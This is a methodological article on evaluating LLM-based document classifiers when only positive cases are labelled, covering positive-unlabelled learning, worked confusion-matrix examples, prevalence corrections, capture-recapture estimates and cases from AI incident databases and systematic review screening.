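# Building negative examples to evaluate LLM-based classifiers when only positive cases have been labelled

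## What can be measured when only positive cases are labelled

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into categories. Researchers now do much of this sorting with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe the kind of document they want, and the model marks each document in a collection yes or no. Some teams use LLMs to find news reports of harm involving artificial intelligence, and others use them to pick papers for a systematic review, a study that gathers and weighs the research on one question. To measure how often the model is wrong, researchers usually compare its output with labels that someone has already checked.

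In many projects, people have confirmed that certain documents belong to the category, but nobody has confirmed that any particular document does not. The team can then count how many known cases the classifier missed, but it cannot count false alarms. Counting those requires a set of negative examples, and the way the team builds that set can determine the score.

A positive is a document that belongs to the category, and a negative is one that does not, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Labelled positives are the positives that people have confirmed. All other documents in the collection form the unlabelled pool, which is mostly negatives but includes some positives that nobody has confirmed, called hidden positives. The classifier flags a document when it answers yes and rejects it when it answers no.

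### Where lists of positives come from

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, and it relies on volunteers to submit reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom had happened to come across an article and sent it in. An event reaches such a database only if someone can detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No claimant has the money to pursue the harm, no journalist writes about it, and it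 never appears on any list. Even when an event is recorded, some news articles about it can be missing, because a contributor may send in two reports of an event that fifty newspapers covered.

Enforcement records have the same gap. *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market, where auditors have confirmed fraud in a few cases. A firm with no finding against it may be honest, may never have been audited, or may have committed fraud that an audit missed, so a blank record "carries no guarantee of compliance".

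Systematic reviews look more promising, because the reviewers did read and reject the other papers that their search returned. However, usable records of those rejections are scarce. When Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025), in *SESR-Eval*, went through the published data files of 169 software engineering reviews, they could use only 24, and two of those listed only the included papers. Some researchers instead rerun the original search and treat every result missing from the review's list of included studies as a rejection. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) describes such a test on 23 reviews from the Cochrane database of medical evidence. The researchers removed papers published after each review, since a later paper can be eligible and still be absent from the list. Even so, their repeated searches often returned a different number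 of records from the original ones. Huotala and colleagues object to the method for these reasons, and also because it gives the same label to papers rejected on their titles and abstracts and papers rejected only after reviewers read the full text.

A subject bibliography is even weaker evidence, because its compilers list only what they found and thought worth listing, and they usually keep no record of what they rejected. The nearest case in the technical literature is the knowledge base, a store of facts that contains only true statements. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that the truth of any statement missing from such a store is unknown. Their survey covers positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, the family of methods for training and evaluating classifiers on data like these. It starts from the fact that an unlabelled item may be either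 a negative or a positive that the labelling process never reached. A work missing from a bibliography may likewise be either.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has a corpus of 20,000 news articles and wants the ones that report AI incidents. There are 500 of them. An incident database lists 300, which are the labelled positives. The other 200 are hidden in an unlabelled pool of 19,700 articles. The team has written a prompt for an LLM, and this model with its prompt and settings is the classifier under test. It flags 90% of the positives and 2% of the negatives. The full counts, which only an all-knowing observer would have, are these:

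| | Flagged | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled positives | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Hidden positives | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Negatives | 390 | 19,110 | 19,500 |
| All articles | 840 | 19,160 | 20,000 |

Adding the two rows of positives together gives the standard confusion matrix, a table with four cells. Flagged positives are true positives (TP, here 450) and rejected positives are false negatives (FN, 50). Flagged negatives are false positives (FP, 390) and rejected negatives are true negatives (TN, 19,110). The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

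- Recall, the share of positives that the classifier flags, is TP / (TP + FN) = 450 / 500 = 90%.
- The false positive rate, the share of negatives that it flags, is FP / (FP + TN) = 390 / 19,500 = 2%. Specificity is one minus this, or 98%.
- Precision, the share of flagged documents that are truly positive, is TP / (TP + FP) = 450 / 840 = 53.6%.
- Prevalence, the share of positives in a stated set of documents, is 500 / 20,000 = 2.5% for the whole corpus.

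Precision is only 53.6% despite a false positive rate of 2% because negatives outnumber positives by 39 to 1. Two percent of the negatives is 390 articles, almost as many as the 450 positives correctly identified. Real screening tasks can be much more imbalanced. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports a model with a recall of 91.18% that wrongly passed 13.62% of the ineligible papers. Its precision was 2.69%. Together, these figures imply that only about one paper in 240 was eligible. Someone who saw only the recall would not know that a reader must go through about 37 flagged papers to find one that is eligible.

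The team in the example does not have all the counts in the table. It knows that the classifier flagged 270 of the 300 labelled positives and missed 30. It also knows that the classifier flagged 570 articles from the pool and rejected 19,130, but not that the 570 consist of 180 hidden positives and 390 false alarms. The labelled positives therefore give only partial counts for the true positive and false negative cells of the confusion matrix, and no counts for the false positive and true negative cells.

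Recall can still be estimated fairly well from labelled positives alone. The team divides 270 by 300 and gets 90%, which is correct here because the classifier does equally well on labelled and hidden positives. This holds if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, an assumption called "selected completely at random" (SCAR). Bekker and Davis note that under SCAR the labels can be used to estimate recall but not, by themselves, precision.

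In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of AI incidents from news in several languages. Their first step was a keyword filter that keeps an article if one of its main keywords appears in a lexicon of more than 100 AI terms. The filter kept 9,138 of 9,561 reports from AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC, a recall of 95.6%. They rightly reported no precision, since the test contained no negatives. In the next step, an LLM decides whether an article describes an AI risk. To evaluate this step, three people labelled a random sample of 2,000 articles about AI. The sample contained both positives and negatives, so the team could report precision (95.5%) as well as recall (97.2%).

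### Why perfect recall proves nothing

A program that flags every document has a recall of 100%, so it gets a perfect score on any test that contains only positives. In the example, it would find all 300 labelled positives and all 200 hidden ones, but its precision would be 2.5%, the same as the prevalence.

This happens in practice. Huotala and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 34,528 papers, of which human reviewers had included 12%. Ministral 8B, a small model, reached a recall of 1.00 with a precision of 0.12. Its precision was no better than the share of included papers in the data, so it was accepting almost every paper. The researchers could see this only because the data for most of their reviews included rejected papers.

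Precision is also uninformative if the test set contains only positives. Without negatives there can be no false positives, so precision is 100% as soon as the classifier flags a single document. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, found this effect in the Huotala benchmark, where the two reviews that contained only included papers raised the average precision by 0.05. They recommend publishing the full confusion matrix so that readers can see the empty cells. Of the 29 papers on LLM screening that they examined, seven did so.

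Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has the opposite problem, because a program that rejects everything can score well. In the example, rejecting all 20,000 articles would be right 97.5% of the time, against 97.8% for the classifier under test. In a medical review described by Madeyski and colleagues, the model gemma:7b found none of 172 relevant papers and still had an accuracy of 96.17%. A useful evaluation needs both recall and a measure of false alarms, but published work often doesn't report both. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) examined 51 articles proposing PU methods and found that seven reported recall and five reported precision.

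### Counting every unlabelled article as negative

The quickest way to fill the empty cells is to treat every unlabelled case as negative. Bekker and Davis call this the simplest and most naive assumption, but add that people often make it because it lets them use ordinary tools without modification. In work on knowledge bases, it is called the closed-world assumption. Some chemistry databases list the proteins that a compound binds to and omit those it does not, and many researchers treat every missing entry as a negative result. In *On the Unreported-Profile-is-Negative Assumption for Predictive Cheminformatics*, Lan, Chandrasekaran and Huan (2017) simulated the effect on models that take such data as input, and found that prediction accuracy generally fell as a larger share of true positives was turned into negatives.

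In the worked example's evaluation, all 570 flagged articles from the pool now count as false positives, including the 180 that are genuine incident reports. The measured false positive rate becomes 570 / 19,700, or 2.9% instead of 2%, and measured precision becomes 270 / 840, or 32.1% instead of 53.6%. Precision changes much more because the 180 miscounted articles are a large part of the 840 flagged articles but a tiny part of the pool of 19,700.

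The shortcut has one valid use, which is to set a lower bound on precision. If the labels are correct, at least 270 of the 840 flagged articles are positives, so precision is at least 32.1%. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) uses public fraud cases in a similar way. It ranks American hospitals by suspicion and compares the ranking with US Department of Justice press releases about fraud, which name about one hospital in 20. Of the 50 most suspicious hospitals, 21 appeared in the releases. The paper treats this overlap as a lower bound on the fraud it detected, since the other 29 may be innocent or may never have faced a case.

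However, a floor is a poor guide for choosing between classifiers. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, Davis and colleagues, 2015) shows that treating the unlabelled set as negative underestimates performance and can lead people to select the wrong model. In the example, suppose a second classifier's prompt relies heavily on cases from the incident database. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. The second classifier flags the same 270 labelled positives, only 100 of the hidden ones, and 420 negatives. If all unlabelled cases are counted as negative, its precision is 34.2% and its false positive rate is 2.6%, both better than the original classifier's. In fact, its precision is 46.8%, its false positive rate is 2.2%, and it misses half of the hidden incidents. A team that revised its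 prompt to improve the first pair of scores would make the classifier miss more of the incidents that nobody had listed yet.

### Taking negatives from the classifier's own rejections

The opposite error is to draw negative examples only from the 19,130 articles that the classifier rejected. The pool may contain hidden positives, so it is reasonable to worry about using all of it, and the rejected articles seem like a convenient source of clearly irrelevant ones.

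By construction, the classifier flagged none of the negative examples, so there are no false positives, the false positive rate is 0%, and precision is 270/270, or 100%.

| Articles that count as negatives | False positives | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19,500 true negatives | 390 | 2.0% | 53.6% |
| All 19,700 unlabelled articles | 570 | 2.9% | 32.1% |
| The 19,130 unlabelled articles that the classifier rejected | 0 | 0% | 100% |

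In the last row, only 20 of the 19,130 articles are hidden positives, so 99.9% of the presumed negatives (documents treated as negative without being checked individually) really are negative. But the test excludes all 390 false alarms, the only articles that could have counted against the classifier. A far worse classifier that flagged 20% of all negatives would also score 0% and 100%. The result therefore doesn't measure the classifier's quality, however large the set or accurate its labels. Few people would do this so openly, but the same circularity can arise less obviously, for instance when a team draws its "irrelevant" articles from an archive that the same model filtered months earlier.

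The evaluation therefore depends on how many of the 570 flagged articles without labels are false alarms. The evaluator first checks whether the labelled positives resemble the hidden ones, then works out how much can be measured from the positives and the pool without any negatives. If that is not enough, the evaluator chooses a source of negative examples and labels them, often with a language model whose judgements must be kept independent of the classifier under test. People then check a random sample by hand to measure the labelling errors and correct the scores. Finally, the evaluator converts those scores into the precision to expect in real use and states what cannot be determined from the constructed set.

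## Checking whether the labelled positives represent all positives

In the worked example, the team measures 90% recall on its 300 labelled positives and assumes the same recall on the 200 unlabelled ones. This assumption is reasonable only if the listed incidents resemble the unlisted ones in the ways that affect the classifier. Volunteers, journalists and auditors do not list incidents at random, so the evaluator has to look for differences between the two groups.

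### The assumption behind a recall figure

Let x stand for the features of a document, such as its wording, source, date and language. Let y = 1 if the document is a positive, and s = 1 if it is on the list of labelled positives. Bekker and Davis describe how positives reach the list with a function called the propensity score:

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1)

The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a positive with features x is on the list. Its average over all positives is the label frequency, c, which in the example is 300/500, or 60%. Under the SCAR (selected completely at random) assumption, e(x) = c for every positive. A fatal crash reported on national front pages and a faulty benefits algorithm reported in one local paper would then each have a 60% chance of being listed.

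Under a weaker assumption, confusingly called "selected at random" (SAR), the chance of being labelled can vary from one positive to another, as long as it depends only on features the evaluator can observe. Bekker and Davis give the example of medical diagnosis, where a sick person's chance of seeing a doctor depends on social class and on how bad the symptoms are. They also describe a special case, the probabilistic gap, in which the positives that look most like negatives are the least likely to be labelled. This case is awkward for evaluation because a classifier is also likely to miss those borderline documents.

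To see how this affects recall, let r(x) be the probability that the classifier flags a positive with features x. By Bayes' rule, positives with features x are e(x)/c times as common on the list as they are among all positives. Averaging r(x) over the list instead of over all positives then gives:

recall on the labelled positives = true recall + Cov(e, r) / c

Measured recall is too high when the covariance is positive, meaning that the cases most likely to be listed are also the easiest to flag. Under SCAR, e(x) does not vary, so the covariance is zero. A skew in which cases get listed does not bias the estimate if it is unrelated to how well the classifier does. For example, if volunteers mostly submit articles they read at weekends, and the classifier does equally well whatever day an article was read, the estimate is still right.

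Any recall figure computed from a list of positives therefore relies on SCAR, or on SAR with each labelled positive weighted by 1/e(x). Saunders and Freitas found five papers that reported the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, on real PU data without mentioning that it was an estimate that depended on SCAR.

### When the listed cases are the prominent ones

Suppose the incident database in the example mostly contains stories from large English-language outlets, and the classifier does much better on those stories than on others. The 500 positives might then divide like this:

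| Source of article | Labelled | Labelled and flagged | Hidden | Hidden and flagged | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large English-language outlets | 275 | 264 | 100 | 96 | 96% |
| Local and non-English outlets | 25 | 6 | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| All positives | 300 | 270 | 200 | 120 | 78% |

The classifier still flags 270 of the 300 labelled positives, so the team still reports a recall of 90%. But it flags only 120 of the 200 hidden ones, or 60%, so its true recall is 390/500, or 78%. It misses 110 incident reports instead of the 50 in the original example, and the team cannot detect this from the labelled data.

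Within each row, the classifier does equally well on labelled and hidden articles, so the error comes entirely from the mix. The list includes 73% of the positives from large outlets but only 20% of the others. If the team knew those two propensities, it could count each labelled article from a large outlet 1.36 times (1/0.733) and each other labelled article five times. The weighted total of flagged articles would be 360 + 30 = 390 out of 500, or the correct 78%. In practice, the team would have to estimate the propensities. Weighting also cannot recover a type of incident that has no chance of being listed, such as the credit-scoring case that Mengesha and colleagues describe, because the list contains no example to weight.

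Official lists can be just as lopsided. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared the deaths that US death certificates attributed to police with a list the *Guardian* had compiled from news reports. The certificates identified fewer than half of the deaths. The odds that they missed a death were 68 times higher if it did not involve a firearm, and ten times higher in the poorest fifth of counties than in the richest. Testing a classifier only on the officially recorded deaths would mean testing it mostly on shootings, so its recall on deaths from Tasers or restraint would hardly affect its score.

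The AI incident databases are biased towards dramatic events reported in English, and they are also far from complete. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that AIID receives only a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in the similar AIAAIC collection were from the United States.

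### Comparing the labelled positives with the pool

The simplest check is a table of the share of articles from each source, year, language and length band in the labelled positives and in the pool. About 99% of the pool is negative, and incident reports may well be longer than ordinary articles about AI, so a difference in average length is weak evidence about whether SCAR holds. Gaps in the labelled positives are more informative. If an outlet supplies a tenth of the pool and none of the labelled positives, or if the labelled positives end a year before the corpus does, the measured recall gives no information about articles from that outlet or year.

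Comparing the list with the 570 pool articles that the classifier flagged is closer to what SCAR requires, since about a third of those articles are hidden positives. But they include only the hidden positives that the classifier can find, so any type of incident it always misses will be absent from the flagged articles.

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. SCAR is equivalent to saying that labelled positives and all positives have the same distribution of features. Since nobody has the full set of positives, the test has to approximate it. In the worked example it would go as follows:

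1. Train a simple model to tell listed articles from unlisted ones, and rank the pool by how much each article resembles the listed ones.
2. Add the top 200 to the 300 labelled positives, as a stand-in for all 500. The figure of 200 comes from the prevalence, which the user must supply.
3. Hand out artificial labels within the 500 at random, each article having a 60% chance, and measure how far the artificially labelled articles differ from the whole 500. Repeat this several hundred times.
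4. Measure the same difference for the real labels. If it is larger than nearly all the artificial ones, reject SCAR.

The version they recommend, based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, kept wrong rejections within the intended 5% on seven real datasets, four tabular and three of images. When the chance of a label depended weakly on one feature, the test detected the violation in 24% to 100% of runs, depending on the dataset. With stronger dependence, it did so in 57% to 100%. Setting the prevalence too high often led the test to reject SCAR when it was true.

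A more basic problem for evaluators is that the second step relies on hidden positives looking like the listed ones to rank them at the top. Teisseyre and colleagues prove that they rank there under SCAR, which is the assumption being tested. If half the hidden incidents look quite different, the top 200 will leave them out, and the test will compare the listed articles with others of the same sort. A rejection is therefore good evidence of bias, but a pass is weak evidence that there is none.

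### Measuring recall by subgroup

The covariance formula suggests the more practical check of whether recall varies between groups of labelled positives. If the classifier finds about 90% of them in every source, language and year, a list that over-represents some sources, languages or years cannot change the recall estimate much. If recall varies, the estimate depends on each group's share of the list.

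Medical librarians have used known positives in this way to test search filters, the standard queries that pick out clinical trials. They call the result relative recall. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested three filters on 1,456 trials from 105 systematic reviews. The best filter found 1,422 of the trials (98%) and missed none in 86 of the reviews. However, 10 of its 34 misses came from a single review, and the weakest filter missed 23 trials in one review. The overall figure would have badly misled someone working on that topic.

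Subgroups often contain too few labelled positives to estimate recall precisely. In the example above, the classifier finds 6 of the 25 labelled positives from local and non-English outlets. That is 24%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 43%. This is enough to show a problem, but too imprecise to correct for it accurately. The remedy is to find more positives of that type, for instance by searching local newspapers directly, before relying on the overall figure.

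### Cases that the model may already know

An LLM may recognise a famous incident from its training data rather than judging it from the article. Public incident databases are on the web, as are news stories and commentary about their cases. If the training data included a statement that a particular robotaxi crash was an AI incident, the model may flag even a vague article about that crash. It has no such advantage on obscure cases. Prominent cases are then more likely to be both listed in a database and flagged by the model, and this positive covariance inflates estimated recall.

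The team can compare recall on incidents from before and after the model's training data cutoff. A drop would suggest that the model recognises older incidents from its training data, though newer incidents may be harder for other reasons. The team can also replace the names of companies, people and places in a sample of articles and run the classifier again. If the model stops flagging articles that still clearly describe the harm and the AI system, it was probably relying on the names.

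The team can cause a similar problem itself if it revises the prompt until the model catches more of the 300 labelled positives, or includes some of them in the prompt as examples. Recall on those articles will then be too high, so the team needs to set some articles aside before it starts work on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend dividing such data by incident rather than by article, because two reports of the same event can be nearly identical, and the prompt could otherwise be tuned on a near copy of a test article.

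### Wrong labels among the positives

Some labelled positives may not be positives, either because someone made a mistake or because the database uses a broader definition than the team does. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* notes that three of the incidents it cites may not count as AI incidents under some definitions, and recommends regular audits of the databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about many cases. A team that wanted only specific events with a real victim would have to remove half of them.

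Suppose that 15 of the 300 labelled positives in the worked example are not incidents by the team's definition, and that the classifier correctly rejects 12 of them. Its recall on the remaining 285 is 267/285, or 93.7%, so the wrong labels lowered its measured recall to 90%. Wrong labels can also raise measured recall. If the classifier flags the same type of non-incident that the database wrongly includes, the test counts its mistakes as correct.

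It is fairer to re-read a random sample of all 300 labelled positives than only the 30 that the classifier missed, with the classifier's answers hidden from the reader and the team's definition written down beforehand. Re-reading only the misses biases the result, because every correction removes a miss and none removes a wrongly credited hit. Feldman and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. The *Guardian*'s definition was broader than the official one, so they removed deaths such as domestic killings by officers and most traffic accidents before comparing the lists.

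### Estimating the total from two lists

A second list of positives, made separately from the first, lets you estimate how many cases both lists miss. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose another organisation has compiled its own list of 200 incident reports in the same corpus, and 120 of them are also among the team's 300. The team's list therefore contains 60% of the second list. If the second list is a fair sample of all incident reports, the team's list also contains about 60% of the total, which must be about 300/0.6 = 500. The general formula, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared cases, is:

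N = n1 × n2 / m = 300 × 200 / 120 = 500

Together the lists contain 300 + 200 − 120 = 380 different reports, so about 120 are on neither. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives a total of 499 reports, with a 95% interval of roughly 456 to 542. Feldman and colleagues had 599 deaths on the newspaper's list only, 36 in the official records only, and 487 in both, and estimated that 44 more were in neither, for a total of 1,166.

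*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for capture-recapture estimation: the population is clearly defined and fixed, cases can be matched reliably across lists, the lists are independent, and all cases are equally likely to appear on any given list. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) adds that neither list may contain duplicates or entries that don't belong, but it requires equal chances on only one of the two lists.

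The weakest assumption is usually that the lists are independent. Two databases that both rely on newspapers will tend to contain the same famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If the example had 160 shared cases instead of 120, the formula would give 375, and the team would conclude that its list covered 80% of all incidents instead of 60%. If cases on one list are less likely to appear on the other, the estimate is too large. With 80 shared cases, it would be 750. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, notes that dependence cannot be detected from two lists alone and recommends using at least three.

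The same bias affects work that resembles incident monitoring. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that the records include 53% to 72% of fatal incidents, but adds that true coverage is lower than this if the media repeat what other sources report. Feldman and colleagues also suspected a link between their lists, because police reports are a source for both news stories and death certificates.

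The obvious pairs of AI incident lists are poor candidates for capture-recapture. Mengesha and colleagues say that AIID and the OECD's incident monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. RiskNet incorporates AIID and AIAAIC, so it cannot independently check either. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) gives no capture-recapture estimate for its merged database of 279,485 aviation accidents and incidents because the database already includes the compilations that could have served as second lists. A regulator's crash filings would pair better with a news-based list, though only for incidents involving vehicles.

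Errors in the lists, by contrast, raise the estimate. If 20 of the 200 entries on the second list are not incidents, they cannot match anything on a clean first list. The correct estimate is then 300 × 180 / 120 = 450, which the false entries inflate by a factor of 200/180. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) derives that, when the first list is complete, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the precision of the second list. Failing to notice that two entries describe the same event also raises the estimate, because it shrinks the overlap.

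Even when the estimate of the total is too uncertain to use, the team can run the classifier on the 80 cases that appear only on the second list, which are confirmed hidden positives. If it flags 48 of them (60%), the 90% recall measured on the original list does not apply to every incident. Cases on the second list may also be relatively prominent, so recall on the positives missing from both lists could be lower still.

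### How RiskNet tested its two stages

Zhang and colleagues built RiskNet, a dataset of AI incidents, from news. Their keyword filter kept 95.6% of the 9,561 articles from AIID and AIAAIC, so it rarely discards the kind of article that those databases contain. This recall is less informative about other articles, because volunteers submit a story after recognising that AI was involved, and the story usually says so. An article that describes a harmful automated decision without using any of the filter's terms is likely to be missing from the databases and to fail the filter.

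This matters because the filter discards so many articles. From one English-language archive it kept 2.3 million of 674 million articles, and the model in the next stage classified 390,000 of those as reports of AI risk. If only one in 10,000 of the discarded articles also reported an AI risk, the filter would have missed another 67,000 reports. Finding out whether such reports exist would require checking a sample of the discarded articles.

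RiskNet's screening also rejected some of the articles in the databases. Its model classed about 8,600 of the roughly 9,500 database reports as describing an AI risk, and the screening for specific, identifiable events kept 6,124 of the 9,561. Some of the rejected reports may have wrong labels, some may fit only a broader definition, and the model may have rejected others by mistake. The published counts do not show how many fall into each group.

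The test of the LLM stage instead used the random sample of 2,000 AI-related articles. The positives in this sample did not depend on what people chose to report, so they represent all positives that passed the filter, not just the famous ones. But the sample cannot be used to assess the articles that the filter had already removed.

Of the 2,000 articles, 600 concerned AI risk, and the model's recall on these was 97.2%. But only 193 of the 600 reported a specific event, while the other 407 discussed risks more generally. The model correctly identified 147 of the 193 event reports, a recall of 76%, and put most of the rest in the discussion category. A team looking for incident reports, as in the worked example, should use the 76% figure. Even if the filter's 95.6% recall holds outside the databases, the two stages together would find only about 73% of event reports.

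The published precision of 95.5% also seems to be accuracy instead. The results for the three categories imply that the model marked 656 articles as being about AI risk and that 583 of them were, a precision of 88.9%. The 583 gives exactly the published recall, so the figures very probably describe the same sample. The model also correctly rejected 1,327 irrelevant articles, so it made 1,910 correct decisions out of 2,000, an accuracy of exactly 95.5%.

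## Estimating performance from positive and unlabelled documents alone

The checks so far concern recall, which the team can measure on its list. The false positive rate and precision depend on how many of the 570 pool articles that the classifier flagged are false alarms. Nobody has read these articles, but the team can still estimate the number of false alarms if it has a figure for the number of positives in the pool.

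### Correcting the false positive rate and precision

Let r be recall, f the false positive rate, q the share of the pool that the classifier flags, and a the prevalence of positives in the pool. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, start from the fact that the pool is a mixture. A fraction a of its articles are positives, and the classifier flags a fraction r of those. The other 1 − a are negatives, and it flags a fraction f of those. Therefore:

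q = a r + (1 − a) f

The team can count q directly and can measure r on its list. Given a value for a, it can solve for the false positive rate:

f = (q − a r) / (1 − a)

The flagged positives make up a r of the pool and all the flagged articles make up q, so:

precision within the pool = a r / q

In the worked example, r is 90%, q is 570/19,700 or 2.893%, and a is 200/19,700 or 1.015%, so a r is 0.914%. The false positive rate is then (2.893% − 0.914%) / 0.98985 = 2.0%, which is correct. Precision within the pool is 0.914/2.893 = 31.6%, or 180 of the 570 articles.

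This 31.6% is lower than the 53.6% given earlier because it leaves out the 270 labelled positives that the classifier also flagged. Adding them back gives (270 + 180) / 840 = 53.6%. The lower figure is more relevant to a team that already has the listed incidents and wants new ones, because the team will have to read about three flagged articles for each new incident.

The formulas use recall on the labelled positives in place of recall on the hidden ones, so they rely on SCAR, or at least on the classifier having equal recall on both groups. In the skewed example of the last section, the classifier flagged only 120 of the 200 hidden positives. With the same 390 false alarms, it would flag 510 pool articles. The formulas would then give a false positive rate of 1.7% and a pool precision of 35%, when the true figures are 2% and 24%. If the labelled positives are easier to detect than the hidden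 ones, the formulas make the classifier look better than it is on both measures.

Jain and colleagues also allow for wrong labels on the list. If only a fraction b of the listed articles are true positives, recall becomes:

r = ((1 − a) × measured recall − (1 − b) q) / (b − a)

In the earlier case where 15 of the 300 listed articles were not incidents, b is 95% and the formula gives a recall of 94.6%, but the true recall was 93.7%. The formula's estimate is too high because it treats the wrongly listed articles as typical negatives. The classifier flags 2% of typical negatives, but it flagged three of these 15. Articles that someone has mistaken for incident reports tend to look like incident reports, so the formula will usually overcorrect.

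### How far the answer depends on prevalence

The team in the example does not know that a is 1.015%. Other values change the results as follows, with r and q fixed at what the team measured:

| Assumed prevalence in the pool | Hidden positives | False positive rate | Precision within the pool | Precision for all 840 flagged articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.9% | 0% | 32.1% |
| 0.5% | 99 | 2.5% | 15.6% | 42.7% |
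| 1.015% (true) | 200 | 2.0% | 31.6% | 53.6% |
| 2% | 394 | 1.1% | 62.2% | 74.4% |
| 3.2% | 633 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Precision within the pool is a multiplied by r/q. Because r/q is fixed at 31.1, doubling the assumed prevalence doubles the estimated precision. The data cannot determine which row is right, but they rule out any prevalence higher than the last row's. 90% of the hidden positives must be among the 570 flagged articles, so there can be at most 633 hidden positives.

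The false positive rate lies between 0% and 2.9% whatever the prevalence, so a team that only needs to know it is below 3% can stop here. Precision within the pool, however, could be anything from 0% to 100%.

An outside estimate of the total number of incident reports narrows this range considerably. The capture-recapture interval in the last section, 456 to 542 reports, implies 156 to 242 hidden positives, which puts precision for all flagged articles between 48.9% and 58.1%.

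### Correcting the AUC

Some classifiers give each document a score instead of a yes or no, and users choose a threshold. Researchers often summarise such a classifier by its AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5.

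With no negatives, the team can compare labelled positives with random pool articles instead. A pool article is a hidden positive with probability a, and under SCAR the labelled positive outscores it half the time. Otherwise it is a true negative. So the AUC measured against the pool is a/2 + (1 − a) AUC, and rearranging gives the correction that Jain and colleagues derive by integration:

AUC = (AUC against the pool − a/2) / (1 − a)

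A classifier that only answers yes or no has an AUC of (1 + r − f)/2, counting each tie as half. The classifier under test has an AUC of 0.9355 against the pool and 0.940 after correction. The correction is small at a prevalence of 1%, but if a fifth of the pool were positive, a measured AUC of 0.80 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.875.

Jain and colleagues tested the corrections on 12 public datasets with full labels, hiding most of the labels and repeating each experiment 50 times. With the true values of a and b, the corrected AUCs were close to the true AUCs. Estimating a and b from the data did not make them significantly worse overall, but the error grew as the estimates became less accurate, and the corrected AUCs then tended to be too high. Without correction, the error was far larger for the area under the precision-recall curve than for the AUC. The researchers recommend publishing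 corrected figures alongside the uncorrected ones, which is sensible because readers can then redo the correction with their own prevalence.

### Bounds from the ranks of known positives

The formulas give a single figure, but recall measured on 300 articles has sampling error. Claesen and colleagues turn that error into bounds on the whole performance curve. Their method works on a list of all documents ranked by score:

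1. Choose a cutoff and find the share of the known positives that rank above it. Resample the known positives many times to get a confidence interval for this share.
2. Multiply the assumed prevalence by the size of the pool to get the number of hidden positives.
3. Assume that the share of hidden positives above the cutoff lies within the interval. The ends of the interval then give the largest and smallest possible numbers of hidden positives there, and the remaining pool articles above the cutoff are false alarms.
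4. Repeat for every cutoff to get an upper and a lower curve.

The method determines only how many pool articles are positive, not which ones. In the worked example, the classifier scores 270 of the 300 known positives above the cutoff, which gives a 95% interval for recall of about 86% to 93%. At that recall, it should flag between 172 and 186 of the 200 hidden positives, which puts the false positive rate between 1.97% and 2.04% and overall precision between 52.6% and 54.3%.

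These bounds are narrow because they assume the prevalence is known. Claesen and colleagues prove that, for any classifier better than chance, assuming more positives lowers the estimated false positive rate. Each extra 100 presumed positives removes 100 articles from the negatives and 90 from the false alarms, which is a larger share of the false alarms because there are fewer of them. Overestimating prevalence therefore gives an upper bound on performance, and underestimating it gives a lower bound. Counting the whole pool as negative is the most extreme underestimate, since it assumes a prevalence of zero.

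A team with a range for the prevalence can use the lower end of the range for the lower curve and the upper end for the upper curve. With 156 to 242 hidden positives, the bounds on precision widen to 48.1% and 58.9%. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about the prevalence, so a better estimate of it would narrow the bounds much more than labelling more positives would. Claesen and colleagues found that their curves closely followed the true ones on a dataset where 49% of the unlabelled cases were positive. However, they warn that precision curves are of limited use when the prevalence is only roughly known.

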